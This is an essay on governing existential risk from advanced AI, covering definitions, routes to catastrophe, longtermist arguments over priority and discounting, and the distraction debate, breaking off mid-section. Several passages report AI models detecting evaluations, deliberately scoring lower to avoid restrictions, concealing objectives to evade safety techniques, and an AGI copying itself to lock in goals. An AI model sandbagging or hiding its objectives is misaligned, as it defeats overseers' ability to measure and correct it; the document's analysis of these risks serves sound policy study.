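# Managing existential risk from advanced AI through technology governance

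## What existential risk from AI is and why it is hard to govern

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. Governing that risk means using laws, treaties, company rules and control over scarce inputs to steer how people develop AI and how far it spreads. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently cut down its potential.

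*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the annual report of the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, kept the structure of Bostrom's definition but referred to humanity instead of Earth-originating intelligence. The change matters for AI because, if machines replaced people and then flourished, intelligent life from Earth would have survived without humanity. Beckstead and Ord's wording counts that outcome as a catastrophe without further argument.

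Catastrophic risk is a wider category that includes very large harm from which people might recover. Laws usually define it by deaths or money lost. An AI system that invents a precedent for a lawyer's brief does ordinary harm. If AI helped criminals black out a country's power grid for a month and thousands died, the harm would be catastrophic, but the country would rebuild. The harm would be existential if AI systems took over the infrastructure that people everywhere depend on and people could never regain control of it.

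*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering short of extinction falls into a lesser class. Bostrom did class a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as an endurable risk, though he insisted that endurable does not mean acceptable. His classification sorts disasters by whether humanity can recover from them. It doesn't determine which of them deserve the most effort, and officials will often be unable to tell in advance whether humanity could recover from a particular disaster.

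Bostrom's definition of existential risk also depends on what people know at the time. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding could not rule that out. Officials dealing with AI also have to make decisions without being able to rule out catastrophe.

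### Four routes to an existential catastrophe

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, names three conditions for it: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The tendency can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In Bostrom's extreme example, a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar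 system into a calculator. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

A second route is misuse for mass-casualty weapons, above all engineered diseases. Natural selection limits how lethal a pathogen becomes, because one that kills too many of its hosts runs out of them. Beckstead and Ord argue that bioengineering could remove that limit. They cite Australian researchers who in 2001 accidentally raised the fatality rate of mousepox, normally harmless to mice, to 60 per cent even in immune animals. AI could enable less skilled people to do such work. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. It remains hard to assess how much the need for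 materials still limits attackers. Most conceivable attacks would leave survivors who could rebuild. An existential catastrophe would require a pathogen that combines high lethality, easy spread and late symptoms.

People might also use AI to seize power permanently. Beckstead and Ord warned that rapid advances could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom imagined a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and so fixes the values of everyone who comes after. He thought advanced surveillance might make a world government immune to revolt. Humanity would survive, but this would still be an existential catastrophe because it would be permanent, unlike a tyranny that falls after ten years. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told prospective investors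 in October 2026 that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries.

In the slowest route to existential catastrophe, people hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until human institutions no longer control anything important. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. It is a form of accumulative risk, meaning existential risk that builds up through many smaller harms instead of one decisive event. The present evidence is modest. Early studies suggest that people who rely on AI tools may think less critically and trust the output too readily, which is far from the end of human influence. But Bostrom, describing a gradual erosion of human values, noted that such a process could be hard to stop once it has started, so the choices that matter might come early, when the harm still looks small.

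### Why ordinary regulation falls short

Regulators of aircraft and medicines learn largely from failure. Investigators find out why something went wrong, and a new rule makes a repeat less likely. Beckstead and Ord point out that nobody can learn this way from an existential catastrophe, so governments have to act before the first case and accept the sacrifices that acting on foresight requires. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* had earlier reached the same conclusion. The argument is weakened a little because regulators can learn from less harmful incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system outside its task. But Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence to say whether the behaviour of today's systems will carry over to far more capable ones, so lessons from these incidents may not apply to the systems that pose the existential risk.

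The size of the loss also changes what counts as a small risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, not counting the generations that would never exist. Beckstead and Ord ask for a baseline of scientific plausibility before governments act on a risk. Once a risk meets that baseline, they ask for a high degree of certainty that all reasonable precautions are in place.

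They expected engineered pathogens, geoengineering and AI all to be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, with small states or even private groups eventually able to cause global trouble. For AI, this is half right so far. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to buy and to hide. Catching up is cheaper through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot produce a model better than the best existing one, but it spreads that model's capabilities to other developers.

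Beckstead and Ord's worry that a technology might develop unexpectedly fast and catch the political world off guard remains relevant. AI companies now worry that this could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, by the company's own count, a figure repeated in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Anthropic has also conceded that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A legislature that needs two years to pass a statute could surely run out of time too.

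Politics also makes the risk hard to govern. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so everyone benefits from it, whoever provides it. A country with a twentieth of the world's people bears the full burden of its own restraint but receives roughly a twentieth of the benefit, so even a government that serves its citizens faithfully will do too little. One country that refuses to cooperate may undo the work of the rest. Companies have the same incentive to do too little. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow its development alone and wants the whole industry to act together.

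Within each country, regulation immediately burdens a few companies and the regulators, while its benefits are spread across everyone and consist of harm that doesn't happen. Beckstead and Ord call this a classic recipe for regulatory failure, and the companies have far more to lose now than in 2014. CBS News put Anthropic's expected value alone at more than $1 trillion. In a case study for Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrast such technologies with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Doing nothing about geoengineering is feasible and perhaps the default, whereas development of a technology that brings quick commercial benefits goes ahead unless somebody steers it.

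Many of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival have not been born. They cannot vote or lobby, and Beckstead and Ord see no easy way to bring their interests into political decisions. Bostrom noted that how much these people add to the case for reducing existential risk depends on whether, and how steeply, one discounts future benefits.

Even officials who accept all of this must choose measures against something they have never seen. Beckstead and Ord thought consensus on such speculative measures would be hard to reach, and disagreement among AI experts was one example. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Three years later a survey of highly cited AI researchers, only 29% of whom replied, found many who thought the chance of an extremely bad outcome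 was not negligible. Bengio and colleagues call the problem facing governments the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, and governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Waiting too long is the harder mistake to reverse, which is some reason to lean towards acting early, though a weaker one where the early rule would itself be hard to undo.

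### How developers build and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a neural network, a web of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model, which makes the weights worth stealing. People in the field measure training compute by the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP.

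Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and acquires broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. They alternate this refinement with tests, including tests for dangerous abilities. They then build the finished model into a larger system with filters, tools and an interface, and the company may use that system internally before any outsider sees it.

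A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and let customers send requests to its servers, where it can watch for abuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the service. Or it can release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing the weights helps researchers and poorer organisations a good deal, but the developer can't recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

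| Stage | What happens | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers gather and filter examples; they can leave out dangerous material | Developers, data suppliers, legislators |
| Pre-training | The model learns from data on very large numbers of chips | Chip makers, data-centre owners, governments that control access to compute |
| Post-training and testing | Developers refine the model and look for dangerous abilities | Developers, outside evaluators, regulators |
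| Internal use | Staff put the model to work, including on AI research | Developers, and regulators or auditors with access |
| Release | The company sells access or publishes the weights | Developers, regulators |
| Operation | Customers use the system; the developer monitors and updates it | Developers, cloud companies, businesses that deploy it; for open weights, mostly whoever runs the copy |

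Testing is a weaker checkpoint than its place in the table suggests, because models now often detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that in some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other stage. Some defences lie outside the life cycle. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can screen its orders regardless of which AI model the customer used.

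### The position in December 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones. Anthropic's prospectus, public since 26 October, warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Nolan's account, it also says that the company's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. It adds that, as a result, the company may become less able to measure the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits human intentions. Firms going public routinely list every danger they can think of, so the general warning proves little, but the admission about measurement is harder to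 dismiss as boilerplate. Inc. Russia reported in November that Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, had warned of a high risk of losing control of AI within three years. He presents this as a personal judgement, and other researchers dispute it. According to Business Standard, nobody had achieved fully autonomous recursive self-improvement by late November.

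### The order of decisions

An official responsible for existential risk from AI first has to decide whether preventing a catastrophe outranks tackling AI's other harms, shares a budget with that work, or is best served by it. The official then needs at least a rough estimate of the risk to judge how much delay or lost benefit a precaution is worth, and after that can choose where to act. Chips are a natural place to look because they come early in the chain and are easy to count, but controlling chips doesn't limit what a developer may do with them. That takes limits on the developers themselves, and somebody able to enforce them. For each finished model, the official also has to consider who gets it, in what form, and how long everyone else has to prepare before similar abilities become common. If those measures look inadequate, the remaining choice is to slow or stop development, which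 requires rival states to reach an agreement and have ways to check each other's compliance. In practice, governments will have to revisit these decisions and make some of them out of order. Methods of checking compliance, for example, take years to build, so someone has to start on them while the estimate of the risk is still in dispute.

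## Whether preventing existential catastrophe should come first

An official who puts existential catastrophe first would fund work on loss of control before work on AI-enabled fraud, even though fraud is already happening and loss of control may never happen. The usual argument for this priority is that humanity's future could be enormous, that an existential catastrophe would destroy it for good, and that hardly anyone is working to prevent one.

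### The argument for priority

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars and that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, every second's delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if minds could run on computers. Bostrom still concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

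The argument does not depend on Bostrom's particular figures. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the expected number of future beings is vast on any reasonable estimate, and that people today can reduce existential risk enough to affect the far future. They conclude in favor of strong longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions people now face, the best options are those that are best for the far future.

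Extinction is permanent, unlike disasters that kill almost as many people. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. With today's population, the first war would leave about 80 million survivors, whose descendants could rebuild over some centuries. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because it also prevents all future lives.

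Neglect matters because the first money spent on a problem usually buys the cheapest and most useful measures. Ord says the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. Such neglect is a reason to spend more now, but that reason weakens as budgets grow.

Bostrom condensed the argument into a rule he called Maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If one policy gives humanity a 91 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and another gives it 90 per cent, Maxipok favours the first, regardless of their effects on wages or liberty.

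### What one century's safety is worth

The argument assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will have the enormous future. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, asks what happens if people face the same danger again in the next century, and in every century after that. He grants people like Bostrom that future people count fully and that expected value is the right guide to decisions. As he acknowledges in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), his model extends one by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

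Let v be the value of one century of human existence and r the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity gets the value of a century only by surviving it. The probability of that is 1 − r for the present century, (1 − r)² for the next, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, which Thorstad takes as a typical pessimistic figure, the future is worth 4v, where v is the value of a century like this one. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a century, the future is worth 999v.

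A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r in total, which is v for this century plus an expected v(1 − r)/r for later ones. The policy's expected gain is therefore fv. If r is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the policy cuts this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent and raises the future's expected value from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v.

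The value of a policy that removes a fixed fraction of the risk does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk gives the policy more danger to remove, but it shortens the future that the policy protects in the same proportion. If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 per cent, and a hundredth of that when the risk is 20 per cent. The headline of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) is a little misleading. Thorstad argues that reducing the risk is worth more if the risk is low, which is a claim about value and not a reason to play down the danger.

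In Thorstad's model, with risk at 20 per cent, removing one percentage point from this century's risk is worth 0.05v, or five years of human existence at its present value. Bostrom's figure for one percentage point was ten million years. The figures differ because Bostrom counted a rise in the chance that humanity *ever* settles the galaxies, and a policy can deliver that only if people also survive all the centuries in between. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists three errors that inflate the value of reducing existential risk: confusing cumulative risk with the risk in one period, ignoring the background risk from other sources, and neglecting how populations change.

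Still, 0.1v is a large gain, equal to the value of ten years of life for all of humanity. To show how modest the gains can be, Thorstad uses the example of a policy that cuts the risk by one trillionth, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. He is surely right about that policy, because with eight billion people alive, a century of human existence contains 800 billion years of life, and a trillionth of that is less than one year. But a cut of one millionth would be worth 800,000 years of life. The model undermines the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically better than other good work, but it leaves open whether it is better.

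Thorstad also tests whether the claim of astronomical value would hold if the future grew more valuable over time. If the value of each century rises in a straight line, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the same 10 per cent cut gains 0.5v at 20 per cent risk. If value rises with the square of the number of centuries, the cut gains 4.5v. If people spread through space in every direction, value might rise with the cube, and the cut would gain 60.5v. Thorstad doubts the cubic case because demographers expect the population to shrink and because the expansion would have to start soon. Exponential growth is a bigger problem for his argument, because at 20 per cent risk the expected value of the future becomes infinite once value grows by 25 per cent a century, or about 0.2 per cent a year. He replies that such growth cannot last, because at 2.1 per cent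 a year, income per person would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. That rules out endless growth, but a long period of exponential growth could still make the cut worth much more than it would be if value stayed constant.

### Whether the danger will pass

The stakes also become astronomical if the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations passing through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control that power. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every century afterwards. If humanity survives this century, it gains v for this century and an expected 999v from later ones. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent raises the chance of gaining that 1,000v by two percentage points, which is worth 20v, or 200 times the gain under constant risk.

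The gain depends on how long the danger lasts and how far it then falls. These figures, from Thorstad's formula, are for the same 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk:

| Risk per century after the perils | 1 century of peril | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

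Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who should spend heavily on staying alive because a long life may follow. If the same daily danger lasted a year, the person would almost certainly die whatever they did, so they would do better to enjoy the time left.

Anyone who thinks that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value needs a reason to expect the dangerous period to be short and the safety afterwards to be nearly complete. Pessimists usually say the risk is high because people have invented powerful new technologies. Thorstad points out that people will presumably go on inventing more powerful ones, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

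One hope is that humanity will become wiser. Ord expects it to mature much as a person does and to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad tries to estimate how much unity could achieve. India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a single world authority would answer to about six times as many people as either government does, and to twenty times as many as the government of a country with 5 per cent. Even a twentyfold rise in concern about a global danger would fall far short of what the pessimist needs. Voters might also reject a government much more patient than they are.

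Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument that Thorstad considers among the best. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and their lives become more worth protecting. A sensible society will therefore move workers and researchers from producing goods to producing safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with consumption and falls with the safety sector's output. Under a range of conditions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risks that worry pessimists most, such as rogue AI and engineered diseases, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. A contributor to the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that the model's optimistic result comes from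 its assumption that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast, but had not checked this.

Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that existential risk is neglected. If governments neglect it because each hopes that others will pay for safety and because elections reward quick results, those causes will probably persist into the next century. So although neglect makes extra work more useful today, it also makes a safe future less plausible.

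Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, since such a disaster is unlikely to hit two planets at once. But Ord puts the natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with a total existential risk of one in six. A colony on Mars would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but we are millennia from building them.

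Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, saying in a note that it raises too many questions for one paper. That argument is the most important one for AI governance. An advanced system that served human purposes might detect engineered pathogens, restrain rival AI systems and enforce agreements that governments today cannot. If it worked, a long period of safety might follow one dangerous transition. However, a system strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would also be strong enough to prevent people from replacing it, so a mistake in its design could be permanent.

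None of the arguments for a time of perils is strong enough to justify confidence in one, but even a small probability of one can greatly raise the expected value of reducing risk now. If someone gives a 10 per cent probability to risk falling to 0.1 per cent after this century, and 90 per cent to its staying at 20 per cent for ever, the 10 per cent cut is worth about 2.1v, roughly twenty times its value under constant risk. This is a real weakness in Thorstad's case, because his objections make a time of perils doubtful but not very improbable.

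However, this reply makes the answer depend almost entirely on the most optimistic future that anyone is willing to take seriously. If the later risk could be as low as one in a million per century, the same cut would be worth 20,000v, and even a 1 per cent chance of that future would add 200v to its expected value. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for this problem, in which small chances of enormous gains come to dominate every decision. An official might reasonably decline to set a department's priorities this way.

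### Survival and the quality of the future

Even if humanity can expect a long future, Maxipok may be the wrong principle to follow. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) accept that the far future matters most but argue that people can improve it in ways other than avoiding catastrophe. In their main example, terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of using advanced bioweapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and entrench authoritarian control, which would lower the value of the future by 5 per cent.

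If a surviving future without such a government has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Under Maxipok, the world government should still be created, because it maximises the chance of survival. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects. The policy's *existential impact* is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of a surviving future without the policy, which here gives +0.01. Its *trajectory impact* is the change in the value of a surviving future, multiplied by the probability of surviving under the policy, which here gives −0.05, for a total of −0.04.

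The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the extinction risk were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the world government would be the better option, at 0.95 against 0.90, and the two options are equal at 5 per cent. The example shows that a policy can make the future safer but worse overall. Officials still have to work out which real policies do this.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, because there would then be little to do except make the good futures more likely. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider several reasons for believing it.

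A society that is good enough to survive might still never find the best way to live. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of an immortal dictator who holds all the power, and who might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. A more careful argument that it would find it gradually is that people soon run out of selfish uses for money, so an immensely rich society would spend most of its wealth on its ideals. But those ideals could be mistaken, and the society might spend its wealth on endless temples to a particular god.

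Another reason for believing Dichotomy is that the value of a future may have an upper limit, which a decent society would reach fairly easily. This has some intuitive appeal, since few people would give up a guaranteed future of a hundred billion happy, free people for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, because ten times as many tormented people seems roughly ten times as bad. If only goodness is limited, a tiny chance of a vast, horrible future could outweigh all the likely good ones. Human survival would then have negative expected value, and the argument would not support Maxipok.

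Or perhaps the best uses of resources are so much better than ordinary ones that a future without them is close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure behaves similarly.

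Their best argument against Dichotomy applies whichever of these views is right. Different groups may divide the future's resources between them, with some using their share superbly and others wasting it. The future's value would then fall between the two extremes, and a small change in how much each group gets would make a small but permanent difference to it. MacAskill and Assadi add that anyone unsure about these questions should spread probability over intermediate futures as well as extreme ones.

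### How institutions could become permanent

To affect the far future, a change also has to last. Extinction is permanent, but empires and constitutions have always decayed. MacAskill and Assadi argue that AI could make other changes last through *lock-in*, in which a civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, but offer no calculation.

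Their main mechanism is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. Human officials die and their successors interpret the rules differently, but an AGI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with the original version to check that its goals had not changed. Space settlement might be a second mechanism. If the distances between stars make a settled star system easy to defend, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely.

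Lock-in could also begin with something temporary. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for ten years, then uses that time to gain another twenty, during which the dictator acquires AGI that makes the regime permanent. A law passed hastily to address an AI emergency could become permanent in a similar way.

AGI might not keep a society unchanged for so long. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, one commenter points out that an AGI would keep gathering evidence, which could change how it understands the concepts used to define its goals. In Thorstad's model, if the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent a century, even a perfectly stable constitution would last only about four centuries on average after this one. Thorstad expects his argument to reduce the value of improving the far future as well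 as the value of preserving it. In the world-government example, it reduces both effects equally, so the world government is still the worse option, but much less is at stake.

### How much of Maxipok survives

Some of the disagreement is about whether Maxipok is only a rule of thumb. The same forum commenters quote Bostrom, who called it at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". A rule of thumb can give bad advice in a hypothetical case and still work better than the alternatives in practice. MacAskill and Assadi find cases where something else beats reducing existential risk, but one critic objects that they haven't shown that people who look for such cases will do better than people who follow Maxipok.

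The disagreement also shrinks because existential catastrophe is defined broadly. A permanent global tyranny counts as one, so Maxipok already recommends preventing it. The critic proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most kinds of lock-in that rule out the best futures leave less than a tenth of the possible value. Most harmful lock-in would then be an existential catastrophe. This is plausible for an immortal dictatorship but harder to believe for a flawed treaty or an unfair division of resources, which are the cases MacAskill and Assadi care about.

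Another commenter offers what is probably the best practical defence of Maxipok. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid ending the world, because they don't have to agree on anything else first. They are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should be permanent, and a government that openly set out to shape humanity's long-term values would give its rivals a good reason to race against it. Survival is therefore a better basis for a treaty than flourishing, though this doesn't show that Maxipok is true.

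People who agree that survival should come first may still not know how to achieve it. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's newsletter summary, objects that people can't follow Maxipok if they don't know whether slowing AI down or continuing alignment research would reduce the risk more. Attempts to improve the future face the same uncertainty, probably to a greater degree, because extinction is at least easy to recognise as a failure.

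Preventing catastrophe and improving the future call for many of the same AI policies. MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying AGI through international agreements or caps on computing power, which would also give people more time to make it safe. They want to prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, and doing so would reduce the risk of a permanent seizure of power. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill calls improving the future a complement to avoiding catastrophe. The aims conflict when safety seems to require concentrated power, for example if governments put all frontier AI under one international project. Such a project might be easier to secure than a dozen companies, but whoever controlled it could be impossible to remove.

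In those cases an official could start from Maxipok and then ask whether the safety measure can be undone. MacAskill and Assadi recommend clauses that make important treaties lapse unless the parties renew them. Such a clause would make the permanent 5 per cent loss in their example temporary, provided someone outside the new authority could enforce the expiry date.

### If the future counts for less

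In all of these arguments, people in the far future count as much as people alive today. Economists often discount future benefits, and rates of several per cent a year are standard in studies of climate policy. At 3 per cent a year, a steady stream of benefits that lasts for ever is worth the same as about 33 years of those benefits at today's value. Cutting the risk of extinction by two percentage points is then worth eight months of human existence at its present value, even if humanity would otherwise be safe for ever. Without discounting, the same cut was worth 20v, or 2,000 years, in the time of perils. Bostrom thought his argument could tolerate some discounting, but at a constant rate of 3 per cent the value at stake is no longer astronomical.

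Discounting reduces the weight of near dangers much less than that of distant ones. At 3 per cent a year, a loss ten years from now keeps about three-quarters of its weight, while a loss a hundred years from now keeps about 5 per cent. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade therefore still has reason to act. The slow loss of human influence over a century would count for much less, although people might already be making the early decisions that lead to it.

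Many philosophers reject discounting based on time alone, because it is hard to see why people should matter less for being born later. Discounting for uncertainty is easier to defend, since a future benefit is worth less if there may be nobody to enjoy it. A constant extinction risk of 20 per cent a century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.2 per cent a year. Thorstad suggests that opponents of longtermism could rely on this uncertainty instead of a preference for the present. That works only if the risk stays high, so it depends on how the dispute over the time of perils is resolved.

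On person-affecting views, people have duties to those who exist or will exist anyway, but no duty to bring extra happy people into existence, so extinction is bad mainly for its victims. Bostrom considered what would follow if none of the people now alive could expect to benefit from settling space. Each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, and he placed the loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. For eight billion people, the loss comes to 320 billion years of life. Removing one percentage point of risk would save 3.2 billion years in expectation, the equivalent of 80 million lives. This benefit doesn't depend on vast numbers of descendants, though how much present people would pay for it is a separate question.

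These views also change which catastrophes matter most. Policies adopted today affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people are born. Someone born under a bad constitution two centuries from now may then be no worse off because of it, since without it they would never have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, the effects of lock-in therefore matter much less after everyone now alive has died. Some people hold a mixed view, that there is no duty to create happy lives but it is wrong to create miserable ones. On this view, a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction.

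Speed also matters more on a person-affecting view. Bostrom argued that if faster progress could let people now alive live far longer, someone with this view should weigh the risk that those people die in a catastrophe against the certainty that many of them will die of old age while waiting. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible regardless of who enjoys it, would always choose safety. Bostrom thought that without the chance of much longer lives, reducing existential risk would be very important on a person-affecting view but would not dominate everything else. Whether reducing that risk came first would depend on detailed calculations about where a particular person could do the most good, and an official would have to make the same calculation for each budget.

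## Whether attention to extinction crowds out other harms

Many critics argue that warnings about extinction divert money and effort from helping people whom AI is already hurting, so an official who funds work on loss of control may be making other problems worse.

### The distraction argument

Critics argue that warnings about extinction prolong other harms, such as bias, surveillance, poor working conditions and environmental damage, by drawing away limited attention, research money and legislative time. Suppose a regulator has twenty investigators working on discriminatory hiring software and moves five of them to frontier models. It then has a quarter fewer people to handle hiring complaints. This could happen even if the existential risk is real, in which case the loss might be worth accepting. To show that the warnings do more harm than good, critics also have to argue that the risk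 is small or that the warnings do little to reduce it.

Participants in the 2022 interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing current issues. The argument became much more prominent in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an editorial, *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

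*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several other versions of this argument. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that concentrating on extinction "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees warnings about extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Thorstad has argued that politicians also use the warnings to hide their failure to deal with present problems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that the public may come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting a future apocalypse.

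Existential risk attracts money and political attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists the international summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, and a Californian bill aimed largely at existential risks. But a donor worried about extinction might never have given the money to a group working on biased hiring software. Showing that existential risk crowds out work on other harms requires evidence of where the money and time would otherwise have gone, which is much harder to get.

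### What people think after reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines with short lead texts, all about existential threats. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

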